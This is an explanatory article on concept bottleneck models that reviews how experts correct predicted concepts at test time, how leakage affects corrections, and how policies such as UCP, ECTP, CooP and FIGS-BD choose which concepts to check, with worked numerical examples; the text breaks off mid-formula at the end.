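# Human corrections at test time in concept-based models: allocation, cost and evaluation

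## Concept bottleneck models and how an expert corrects them

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of concepts, which are human-readable attributes such as "striped chest" or "bone spur", and then predicts a label from those concepts. An expert who spots a wrongly predicted concept can replace its value while the model is in use and obtain a new label. This replacement is called an intervention, and it is a correction if the new value is the true one. A model may have a hundred concepts and a hospital thousands of images, so someone has to decide which concepts the expert checks and on which inputs.

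Systems for recognising faces and identifying animals already used the two-step design in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the design with deep networks and focused on interventions, which earlier work had not explored.

### From photograph to label, and back

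Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small CBM that distinguishes Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Its six concepts are warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. In their example of a correction, the model fails to detect the striped chest of a bird in a photograph, so the second step, which predicts the species from the concepts, gives the wrong label. The user sees the stripes in the photograph and switches the concept on. The second step then runs again on the corrected concepts and gives the right label. The user only needs to recognise a stripe, which is much easier than recognising a species.

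The first part of the model is the concept predictor, g, and the second is the label predictor, f. For an input x with k concepts,

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ),

where ĉ is the list of k predicted concept values and ŷ is the predicted label. Suppose the expert corrects a set S of concepts. In the notation of Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, the new label is

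ŷ = f(ĉ outside S, c inside S),

where c stands for the true values. Only f runs again. In a plain CBM the concepts outside S keep their old predictions, even where the correction has made them implausible.

Correcting a single concept can change the predicted label, as in this example with invented numbers. Let f be a logistic regression, as in the sparrow model, which adds up the weighted concept values and converts the sum into a probability for species A. Suppose the other five concepts and the constant term contribute −1, and striped chest has a weight of 3. If g gives striped chest a value of 0.1, the sum is −0.7 and the probability of species A is about 33%. If an expert corrects the value to 1, the sum is 2 and the probability is about 88%. If the weight were 0.3, the same correction would not change the label.

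An intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world. Koh and colleagues give a hypothetical in which swelling accompanies severe arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's "swelling" value can still improve the predicted grade, because f, which maps concepts to the grade, only requires swelling to be a good predictor. However, an intervention can change the label only if the model computes the label from the concepts. Many networks predict concepts as a side output and compute the label separately, so an expert's edits to the concepts have no effect on the label.

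### Training schemes, soft and hard values, and leakage

Training a CBM takes examples that carry both a label and concept annotations. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- In independent training, developers fit g to predict the concepts from the input and separately fit f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, they fit g first and then fit f on the values that g predicts.
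- In joint training, they fit both parts at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. Only the independent scheme trains f on the kind of value an expert later supplies, and the schemes differ in how much they gain from corrections.

Developers also choose the form in which g passes concepts to f. Soft values are probabilities, so a concept to which g assigns 0.7 enters f as 0.7. Hard values are zeros and ones, usually obtained by rounding at 0.5, so the same concept would enter f as 1. Some models pass logits, the unbounded scores that a network converts into probabilities.

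Soft values usually give better labels, partly because of leakage, which means that the predicted scores carry information about the label beyond the meaning of the concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, the concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are false for every image, so knowing their true values doesn't help predict the label, but soft scores can still predict it better than hard ones. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found the same pattern in synthetic data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with soft values and fell to about 0.5 with hard ones.

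*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the definition into a quantity,

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, c here stands for the hard values and ĉ for the soft ones. The formula gives the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hard values are known, minus what remains when the soft scores are known as well. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, add a second kind, in which one concept's score carries information about another concept.

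Leakage matters because a correction may overwrite the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records, and training can encode that information in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who then corrects the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

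*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real concept sets nearly always omit something the label depends on and a model without leakage cannot use it. On a version of the bird data cut down to 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM labelled 47.6% of images correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units beside the concepts reached 73.3%, and it still improved when the simulated expert corrected its concepts. Other leaky models in the same experiments hardly improved under correction. The arguments for and against leakage are partly compatible, since leaked information seems to do little harm to corrections if it sits where the correction does not overwrite it and if f has learned to use the corrected values.

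### The experiments of 2020

Koh and colleagues tested interventions on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity, which the team compressed to four levels, 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) in different parts of the knee. The team treated the grade as a number and measured the root mean square error (RMSE), so an error of 0.4 means that predictions typically miss by just under half a grade.

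They fixed the order of the corrections in advance. On a validation set, which is data held back from training, they corrected each concept on its own and measured how much the predicted grades improved. They then ranked the concepts by that gain and used the same ranking for every test X-ray, correcting the top concept first, then the top two, and so on. Two corrections per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, compared with 0.441 for an end-to-end network without concepts. The ranking was crude because it ignored differences between X-rays and, since it scored each concept alone, could put two concepts that carry much the same information next to each other at the top.

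For the bird photographs, which come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), the team corrected concepts in groups. For example, the dataset has a separate yes-or-no attribute for each possible wing colour, and a single query returned the true answer for all of them, much as a person would name the colour. If a body part was hidden in the photograph, the procedure set its attributes to zero. The team corrected the groups in random order because it had also retrained the final models on the validation data, which left no data for computing a ranking.

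Corrections also reduced the error substantially on CUB, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, and Koh and colleagues suspected that many of the random queries were irrelevant to the bird in question. Before any correction, the CBMs mislabelled between 20% and 24% of the birds, depending on the training scheme, against 17.5% for the end-to-end network. They had no such deficit on the X-rays.

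The simulated "expert" was a program that copied the dataset's concept labels, and no radiologist or birder took part. For the X-rays this is a fairly reasonable stand-in, since most of the concept labels record what a single radiologist saw. Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might beat either alone, but said that showing this would need studies with people. They called the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

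Recent papers still simulate the expert. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces predicted concepts with their true labels one group at a time, following the 2020 procedure, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports results on CUB as the share of corrected concepts rises. Studies with real people have begun to appear, with less favorable results. In the expert study of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people's interventions lowered the model's accuracy.

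### Intervention curves, policies and value-setting rules

Researchers usually present such an experiment as an intervention curve, which plots label accuracy or error against the number of concepts corrected. The curve runs from no corrections to every concept corrected. For a given plain CBM, the order of corrections doesn't affect either end, since f receives the same input once every concept is corrected. With a good order, the curve improves after fewer corrections. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which lets them compare orders using a single number for each.

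An intervention policy is the rule for which concepts the expert checks, on which inputs and in what order. Koh and colleagues used two policies, the fixed ranking for X-rays and a random order for birds, although later papers sometimes credit them only with the random one. Most newer policies score each concept, for example by how uncertain the model's prediction of it is, and the expert checks the highest-scoring concepts first.

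The value-setting rule, rather than the policy, determines which number goes into the model once the expert has answered. If f takes zeros and ones, the answer goes in as it is. If f takes logits, "yes" has no obvious value, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's logits over the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They suspected that this workaround partly explained why corrections helped their sequential and joint bird models less. When they trained a joint model that passed probabilities to f, its error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but it responded better to corrections.

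*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) compared combinations of policy, which selects the concepts to correct, and value-setting rule on CUB. It calls the value-setting rule the "intervention strategy", a term that Shin and colleagues use for the choice of concepts. In a plain CBM, the policy mattered far more than the value-setting rule. With probabilities set to 0 or 1, the normalised area under the accuracy curve was 0.955 when the least certain concepts came first and 0.893 in random order, while changing the value-setting rule moved the area by less than 0.01 under either policy. However, in a model that also represents how concepts vary together and was trained with interventions, switching from the 0-or-1 rule to the percentile rule reduced the area under random order from 0.885 to 0.780. A comparison of two policies therefore means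 little unless both use the same value-setting rule. These figures come from one dataset and a handful of training runs per model.

### The datasets behind most of the evidence

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each dataset appears in 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020. CUB appears in 72 of the papers. The table also gives the number of concepts that Koh and colleagues kept for CUB and OAI, and that Shin and colleagues kept for SkinCon, a collection of skin images.

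| Dataset | Input | Label | Examples | Concepts supplied | Concepts kept | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird photograph | One of 200 species | 11,788 | 312 | 112 | 72 |
| SkinCon | Skin photograph | Benign or malignant | 3,230 | 48 | 22 | 15 |
| OAI | Knee X-ray | Severity grade, 0 to 3 | 36,369 | 18 | 10 | 6 |

In CUB, crowdworkers labelled the attributes and often disagreed. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow is labelled black-winged. They also dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species. Most later work uses the resulting 112 concepts, which form 28 groups.

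The images in SkinCon come from Fitzpatrick 17k, a larger skin disease dataset, and domain experts annotated each one with clinical terms such as "plaque". Shin and colleagues kept the concepts that occur in at least 50 images. Since 87% of the images belong to one class, they report the average of the two classes' error rates.

How much corrections can achieve depends heavily on the dataset. When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the error fell to zero on CUB but stayed at about 29% on SkinCon. In CUB, the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept values, so correcting all of them practically identifies the species. SkinCon's 22 concepts leave much of the difference between benign and malignant lesions unexplained, and no correction policy can supply the missing information.

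### A table of inputs and concepts

An expert with one input chooses which of its concepts to check, but an expert with many inputs must also choose which input to check. These options form a table with a row for each input and a column for each concept, and each check covers one cell. The invented example below shows the probabilities that a model might give to four concepts in four photographs.

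| | Striped chest | White throat | Crested head | Plain sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Photograph 3 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Photograph 4 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Suppose the expert has a budget of four checks. Allocating them by row, the expert could check everything in photograph 2, where the model is least sure, and accept the other three photographs as they are. Allocating them by column, the expert could check the striped chest in all four photographs, which is easy to organise but uses a check on photograph 1, where the model is almost certain. Choosing cell by cell, the expert could check the four values nearest to 0.5, three of them in photograph 2 and one in photograph 3.

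The last plan, which looks the most sensible, depends on the model being uncertain about the concepts it gets wrong. If photograph 4 does show a striped chest, the model's confident prediction is wrong, and only checking the column would reveal the mistake. An uncertain concept may also have little effect on the label, as the small weight in the earlier example showed.

Let Sᵢ be the set of concepts that the expert checks on input i. Under equal allocation, every Sᵢ has the same size. A shared budget limits only the total number of checks across all inputs, so the expert can check many concepts on a hard input and none on an easy one. Both 2020 experiments used equal allocation, and the X-ray experiment filled the table column by column. Skirzyński and colleagues also cap the number of checks per input in their 2026 benchmarks.

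Real tables are large. Shin and colleagues' test set for CUB has 5,794 photographs and 112 concepts, which makes 648,928 cells, or 162,232 if the expert answers by group. Even the two corrections per image in the X-ray result add up to 22,640 answers over the 11,320 test X-rays. Whether the expert can shift effort between rows also depends on how the cases arrive. A department with a backlog of scans can compare cells across the whole table, but one that has to decide each case as it comes in sees only one row at a time.

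## Choosing which concepts to correct on a single input

An expert who has time to check only a few concepts in a photograph usually checks them in the order of a score that a program gives to each concept. In 2023, Shin and colleagues compared six such scores. The order matters because mistakes in the concepts can lead to a wrong label. In their CUB experiments, a single wrongly predicted concept raised the label error by 25%.

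### Six scores for ranking concepts

In the formulas below, sᵢ is the score of concept i, ĉᵢ is the model's predicted probability for that concept, cᵢ is the concept's true value, and ŷ is the predicted distribution over labels.

Random selection (RAND) draws each sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It uses no information about the model or the input and is the baseline for the other methods. If the model already predicts most concepts correctly, most random checks only confirm a prediction.

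Loss on concept prediction (LCP) is the opposite extreme. It ranks concepts by the size of the model's actual mistake:

sᵢ = |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|

LCP can't be used in practice because it requires knowing cᵢ, which is what the expert is meant to provide. Shin and colleagues included it to indicate how much a policy could gain by locating mistakes perfectly. It isn't a strict upper limit, however, because the concept with the largest error may hardly affect the label.

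Uncertainty of concept prediction (UCP) replaces the unknown mistake with the model's own doubt:

sᵢ = H(ĉᵢ) = −ĉᵢ ln ĉᵢ − (1 − ĉᵢ) ln(1 − ĉᵢ)

The entropy H is highest at 0.5, so for yes-or-no concepts the expert starts with the one whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5. This order misses confident mistakes, as in the example of the four photographs, and does not take f into account. UCP did worse than the other scores on synthetic data with extremely noisy inputs, or with concept values that varied a lot within a class. Shin and colleagues suspect that uncertainty is barely related to mistakes once the concept predictor is that inaccurate.

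Contribution of concept on target prediction (CCTP) ignores doubt and looks at the label predictor instead:

sᵢ = Σⱼ |ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ|

Here fⱼ is the output for class j. The derivative measures how strongly that output changes with a small change in the concept, and multiplying it by ĉᵢ gives roughly the concept's current contribution. Because of this multiplication, CCTP can catch concepts that the model wrongly predicts as present, but rarely ones that it wrongly predicts as absent. For example, if a bird has a striped chest but the model gives that concept 0.02, the score is close to zero however much the stripes matter. CCTP also works less well when about half of the concepts are true for a typical input, because the label then depends on many concepts at once and no single contribution stands out.

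Expected change in target prediction (ECTP) combines doubt and effect. For each concept, the program tries both possible answers, measures how far each would move the label distribution, and weights the two results by how likely the model considers each answer:

sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ if cᵢ = 1 ‖ ŷ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a label with two values and probabilities p and q, it is

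D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

ECTP gives a high score to any concept whose correction could change the label prediction a lot, even if the change is away from the true label. Like UCP, it depends on well-calibrated concept probabilities, because when the model is confidently wrong about a concept, the effect of correcting it gets a tiny weight. ECTP also needs extra runs of f to try both answers for every concept.

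Expected uncertainty decrease in target prediction (EUDTP) tries out the same answers but measures how much more certain the label becomes:

sᵢ = H(ŷ) − [(1 − ĉᵢ) · H(ŷ if cᵢ = 0) + ĉᵢ · H(ŷ if cᵢ = 1)]

The formula printed in the 2023 paper has the opposite sign from the version above, but the paper describes choosing the largest expected decrease in entropy, which matches the version above. This criterion can penalize useful corrections, because an answer that makes the model less confident in a wrong label raises its uncertainty. In the CUB experiments, EUDTP did worse than random order on sequentially or jointly trained models.

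### The scores on one input

A small model with invented numbers shows how the scores come to disagree. Let the label predictor be

f = sigmoid(4c₁ + 2c₂ + 0.5c₃ − 3),

where the sigmoid function converts a sum into a probability, and let input A have the predicted concepts (0.9, 0.6, 0.5). The sum is 3.6 + 1.2 + 0.25 − 3 = 2.05, so the probability of a positive label is 0.886.

Under UCP the expert checks c₃ first, because the model has no idea whether it is true. For ECTP, the program tries out both answers for each concept. If c₁ is false, the sum falls to −1.55 and the probability to 0.175, which is a divergence of 1.348 from the original prediction. If c₁ is true, the probability only rises to 0.921, a divergence of 0.0065. The model considers the first answer 10% likely and the second 90% likely, so the score is

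0.1 × 1.348 + 0.9 × 0.0065 ≈ 0.141.

The same calculation gives 0.062 for c₂, whose two answers lead to probabilities of 0.701 and 0.945, and 0.003 for c₃, whose answers lead to 0.858 and 0.909. Under ECTP the expert therefore checks c₁ first. The table also gives the other scores a program could compute without knowing the truth. CCTP is computed on the sum before the sigmoid.

| | c₁ (0.9) | c₂ (0.6) | c₃ (0.5) | Checked first |
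|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.693 | c₃ |
| CCTP | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 | c₁ |
| ECTP | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.003 | c₁ |
| EUDTP | 0.059 | −0.016 | −0.002 | c₁ |

UCP and ECTP rank the concepts differently because UCP depends only on the output of the concept predictor, where c₃ is about as likely to be true as false and c₁ appears nearly certain. ECTP also takes account of f, where c₃ has an eighth of the weight of c₁. In this model the label is positive exactly when c₁ is true, because the sum is at least 1 when c₁ is true and at most −0.5 when it is false, whatever the other two concepts are. An expert who follows UCP would check c₃ and c₂, neither of which can change the label, before checking c₁, which can.

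ECTP's ranking is correct here only if the model's probability of 0.9 is well calibrated. If concepts to which the model gives 0.9 were actually true 99.9% of the time, weighting the two outcomes by their real frequencies would give c₁ a score of about 0.008, and c₂ would be the better concept to check first.

The two negative numbers in the EUDTP row mean that checking c₂ or c₃ is expected to make the label less certain. In a consistent probability model this can't happen, because learning a fact never raises expected uncertainty. It happens here because f takes 0.6 as the degree to which a concept is present, and its output for a concept that is "60% present" differs from the average of its outputs for present and absent. The row also shows a weakness of rewarding certainty. If the expert finds that c₁ is false, the label flips, which is the most useful result a check on this input could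 have, but the entropy rises from 0.355 to 0.464, which lowers the EUDTP score. Concept c₁ still ranks first because the far more likely answer, "true", makes the label more certain.

LCP's ranking depends on the true concept values. If all three concepts are true, the prediction errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, so LCP ranks c₃ first even though the predicted label is already correct. If c₁ is false, its error is 0.9 and LCP ranks it first.

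### Results on birds and skin lesions

On CUB, correcting 20 concepts per photograph reduced the label error by less than 4 percentage points in random order and by more than 16 in UCP order. To halve the error, the simulated expert had to correct 43 concepts in random order but only 12 in UCP order. UCP probably does so well despite ignoring f because the task is to tell 200 species apart. Most of the 112 concepts matter for some of those species, so a doubtful concept rarely resembles c₃ in the example.

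On SkinCon, ECTP did best, though its lead over random order was smaller than the leads on CUB. With sequential or joint training, corrections raised the average error on SkinCon under every score, so the order mattered even less. LCP performed very well on all of Shin and colleagues' datasets, which suggests that better estimates of where the model is wrong would still bring large gains.

Later work, including a 2025 comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues, supports the advantage of UCP over random order on CUB. It also supports the view that UCP works only as well as the predicted concept probabilities it uses. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the concept predictor with a different loss and reports that the better uncertainty estimates made corrections more effective. On CUB, these models gained more from corrections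 than ProbCBM, which was built to represent uncertainty about concepts. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, ProbCBM overtook them after about eight corrections.

Correcting concepts in a better order doesn't fix leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that correcting several concepts can increase the error of an ordinary CBM, and attributes this to leakage. The finding held under both of the policies tested for choosing the order of corrections.

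Many papers only test random selection. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* draws concept groups at random, repeats this five times and averages the results. Random selection is reasonable for comparing models, but the curves understate what an expert could achieve with the same number of answers in a sensible order.

### CooP: doubt, influence and price in one score

ECTP has a fixed recipe for combining doubt and effect. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead let data decide how much each should count. Their policy is called Cooperative Prediction, or CooP, and its score for concept i is

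scoreᵢ = α · CPUᵢ + β · CISᵢ − γ · qᵢ.

CPU, the concept prediction uncertainty, is the same entropy as in UCP. CIS, the concept importance score, is the expected effect of the answer on the probability of the currently predicted label k:

CISᵢ = |E[p(y = k) after the answer] − p(y = k) now|

The expectation averages over the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The last term, qᵢ, is the cost of asking about the concept. Chauhan and colleagues rescale the three terms to lie between 0 and 1, then search for the values of α, β and γ that work best on a validation set. Because only these three weights need tuning, a small validation set is enough. On CUB, CooP reached its best performance with less than 20% of the available validation data.

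On input A, the uncertainty terms for c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.693, as in the table, and the importance scores are 0.040, 0.039 and 0.002. At equal prices, CooP ranks c₂ first over a wide range of weights, because c₂ nearly matches c₃ in uncertainty and c₁ in importance. UCP, ECTP and CooP therefore select three different concepts, and correcting the one CooP selects cannot change the label.

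c₁ and c₂ nearly tie in importance because the formula takes the mean over the possible answers before the absolute value, so a rise after one answer partly cancels a fall after the other. If the label probability were a linear function of the concept, the cancellation would be complete and every concept would have an importance of zero. Taking absolute values first would not put c₁ ahead either, since the average movement would be 0.102 for c₁ and 0.110 for c₂. A 10% chance of a collapse and a 40% chance of a moderate drop are about equally large on average, and ECTP separates them only because the Kullback-Leibler divergence grows more than proportionally with the size of the movement.

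Both terms rely on the model's probabilities, so Chauhan and colleagues first calibrate these probabilities with isotonic regression. This method fits a rising step function to past cases so that concepts with a calibrated probability of 0.7 are true about 70% of the time.

They tested CooP on CUB, on OAI and on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with labels extracted from radiologists' reports. For CheXpert they used "no finding" as the label and the 13 other observations as concepts, so the concepts largely determine the label. They compared four other ways of choosing:

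- Random chooses the next concept at random.
- Greedy is a single order for all inputs, learned on the validation set.
- AFA is a method from active feature acquisition, a field that Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe as acquiring features one after another for each case and trading predictive performance against cost. It learns its choices by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward.
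- Skyline uses the true label to find the concept that helps most at each step. No real policy could do this, so it approximates a ceiling.

CooP did better than Greedy on all three datasets, and Greedy did better than Random. AFA was inconsistent: it started poorly on CUB and OAI before improving quickly, overtook CooP by a small margin on OAI after the first few queries, and failed to beat Random on CheXpert. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this partly to its need for much more data. Skyline clearly outperformed every usable policy.

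In the abstract, Chauhan and colleagues report that CooP has a 5 to 10% advantage over competitive baselines after five queries, but in the results section they report a 20 to 25% advantage over any order fixed in advance. They don't reconcile the two figures, and the smaller one is safer to rely on. On CUB, they also ran the policy with only the uncertainty term and with only the importance term. Either term alone beat Greedy, and using both beat using either alone.

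In one photograph used to compare Greedy and CooP, Greedy queries the bill shape and the wing colour, which are easy to see and which the model can infer by itself. CooP instead chooses the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the wing shape, which the closed wings hide. The simulated expert can still supply the wing shape because it copies the species-wide labels, but a person looking at the photograph could not. Any score based on uncertainty tends to favour concepts that are hard to see, so simulations of this kind probably overstate how well such scores would work with people who have only the image.

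*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) also uses a score that combines uncertainty with influence, but to decide which concept labels to acquire during training rather than to choose corrections at test time.

### Scoring combinations of concepts

All the scores so far rate concepts one at a time, which can fail when concepts affect the label only in combination. Suppose that the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is true, and that the model gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. Correcting either concept alone leaves the label's probability at 0.5, so CCTP, ECTP and EUDTP give both concepts a score of zero, even though correcting both would determine the label. UCP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the label prediction.

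In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) score combinations of concepts directly. Their method, FIGS-BD, replaces the label predictor with a sum of small decision trees and uses the trees to choose which concepts the expert should check. It first rounds the predicted concepts to zero or one, then uses the FIGS algorithm (Fast Interpretable Greedy Sum-Trees) to fit the trees so that their sum reproduces the original label predictor's output. For the bird data this took 30 trees, each at most three splits deep.

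Each photograph follows one path through each tree. The path tests whether up to three concepts are present, such as long legs or webbed feet, and ends with a contribution for each of the 200 species. FIGS-BD ranks the paths by how much the absolute size of these contributions varies across species, because a path that adds the same amount to every species doesn't help tell them apart. The expert checks all the concepts on the top path and then moves to the next. In Shen and colleagues' illustration, the model wrongly sees long legs on a bird, perhaps because long-legged birds often stand in water. The method selects "long legs" and one other concept to check, and correcting them gives the right species.

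The bird experiments used CUB and TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between the training and test photographs. Before any correction, the tree model was slightly less accurate than the linear CBM it imitated, at 75.9% against 79.8% on CUB and 47.9% against 51.8% on TravelingBirds. It overtook the linear model after three rounds of checks on CUB and one on TravelingBirds. On TravelingBirds, it took 7 rounds to reach the accuracy that the linear model reached after 30.

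Each round covers up to three concepts, so 7 rounds can require up to 21 answers. The two models also differ in more than their policy for choosing concepts. The tree model has a different label predictor and receives corrections as zeros and ones, while the linear model receives percentiles of its training values. A better-controlled experiment kept the linear CBM and changed only the source of the recommendations. The trees' recommendations again did far better than a ranking based on the linear model's own weights.

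That linear ranking multiplies each predicted concept value by its weight for each species and takes the variance of the absolute values, much like CCTP. This causes a problem in the bird models, where the values are logits. A logit of zero means the model is completely undecided, but it gives the concept the lowest possible score, so the expert ends up checking concepts the model is already confident about.

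The linear ranking did worse than choosing at random on two text datasets: AGNews, where the model sorts news articles by topic, and CEBaB, where it predicts the star rating of a restaurant review. Neither dataset has concept labels made by people for this purpose, so three PhD students annotated a small set of inputs that the model had misclassified. Shen and colleagues then counted the rounds of corrections each method needed to fix the prediction. The tree-based ranking needed the fewest, and the other methods also failed on every input it could not fix. In one case, the model gave a review five stars instead of four because it had relied too much on the concept "customer expectations", which the review never mentions. The tree-based ranking included this concept in its first recommendation, and no other method fixed the error.

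Shen and colleagues compared FIGS-BD only with random order and the linear ranking. The main gap in this evidence is the lack of a comparison with UCP, ECTP or CooP, which leaves untested whether FIGS-BD improves on a simple uncertainty ranking. The method also discards the model's uncertainty when it rounds the concepts, so a concept at 0.51 and one at 0.99 become the same input to the trees.

In their 2026 benchmarks, Skirzyński and colleagues instead score a set of concepts by its responsiveness, which is the probability that the expert's answers to it would change the predicted label. In the case where exactly one of two concepts must be true, the pair has a responsiveness of 0.5. For each input, a program finds the most responsive set within the budget, and the expert skips the input if that set's responsiveness is 0.2 or less. On input A, every set that includes c₁ has a responsiveness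 of 0.1 and every other set has 0, so the expert would skip it. ECTP has no such threshold, so the expert would still check c₁.

In Skirzyński and colleagues' main test, a CBM sorted pictures of fictional robots into two types. Supplying the true value of at most one concept per robot raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 91.8%, almost the 92.0% reached by correcting every concept on the selected robots. However, the model has only seven concepts, and the test used the same selection rule throughout, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the rule.

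*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with a mathematical guarantee for a related problem. The method chooses which of the model's own concept predictions to consult for a medical diagnosis, with the aim of keeping the explanation short. Choosing the next concept to consult has the same structure as choosing the next one to correct, although no person corrects anything here. The method links every two possible cases that have different diagnoses. Consulting a concept removes the links of all cases that its value rules out, so the method picks the concept that is expected to remove the greatest total weight of links.

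Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two concepts is true. There are four possible combinations, two for each label, and four links between combinations with different labels. Learning the value of one concept leaves two combinations and one link, so the method counts that concept as useful even though it doesn't help predict the label by itself. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues prove that choosing concepts greedily in this way removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the link weight that the best policy with the same budget would remove. The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. An irrelevant concept that is true half the time would also remove three quarters of the weight, which is one reason the method ends by deleting concepts from the explanation if the diagnosis doesn't need them.

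### Fixed orders and orders recomputed after each answer

The order in which an expert corrects concepts can be the same for every input, depend on the input, or also change with each answer. The X-ray ranking of 2020 and Chauhan and colleagues' Greedy order are both the same for every input. For Greedy, Chauhan and colleagues choose each concept assuming that the expert has already supplied those above it, which keeps two concepts that carry the same information from ending up side by side at the top, as they could in the 2020 ranking. A fixed order needs no computation while the model is in use, but the expert ends up checking concepts that the model already has right.

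A fixed correction order can look better than it is when it is compared only with random selection. *TRACE* (2026) assesses how glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, responds to treatment over a series of scans. The paper ranks concepts by how much correcting each one helps and compares this order with random selection, using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight. After six corrections, the score was 0.481 with the ranked order and 0.392 with random selection, which the paper takes as evidence that the ranking identifies important concepts. However, the score was also 0.481 before any correction and at every step of the ranked order, so the ranked corrections avoided the drop seen with random selection but did not improve the score.

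UCP, ECTP and the other scores of 2023 depend on the input, but Shin and colleagues compute them only once for each input and then correct concepts in the resulting order. CooP recomputes its scores after every answer. Recomputing matters when one answer makes another unnecessary. Suppose that either a bone spur or a narrowed joint is enough for a severe grade, and that the model's predictions for both are uncertain. The initial scores may rank them first and second. Once the expert confirms the spur, the narrowing can no longer change the grade, and a recomputed score would rank it last.

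In a plain CBM, recomputing UCP scores after a correction does not change them, because the other concept predictions stay the same. Only scores that involve f, such as ECTP or the importance term in CooP, change after a correction. In models that revise their other concept predictions after each correction, UCP scores can change too.

There is little direct evidence on how much it helps to recompute the concept ranking after each answer. CooP beats Greedy, but CooP both adapts to the input and recomputes, and Chauhan and colleagues did not test the full CooP score with concepts ranked only once per input. In their ablation, the version with only the uncertainty term, whose order cannot change after an answer, already beat the fixed order on CUB, which suggests that at least part of the advantage comes from adapting to the input.

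Some recent work uses a language model to choose a sequence of corrections. In *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (2026), Qwen chooses up to five edits from ten candidate concepts. In 25 of 2,700 decisions, it kept proposing unavailable edits, and the program substituted the best edit on record. The paper therefore describes the experiment as an oracle-assisted robustness check rather than a deployable policy.

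Recomputing also makes it possible to stop early. For a task in which a model validates Sudoku boards and declines to label the uncertain ones, Skirzyński and colleagues use a rule from Joren and colleagues that scores each unchecked concept by

ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ) · |f if cᵢ = 1 − f if cᵢ = 0| / price.

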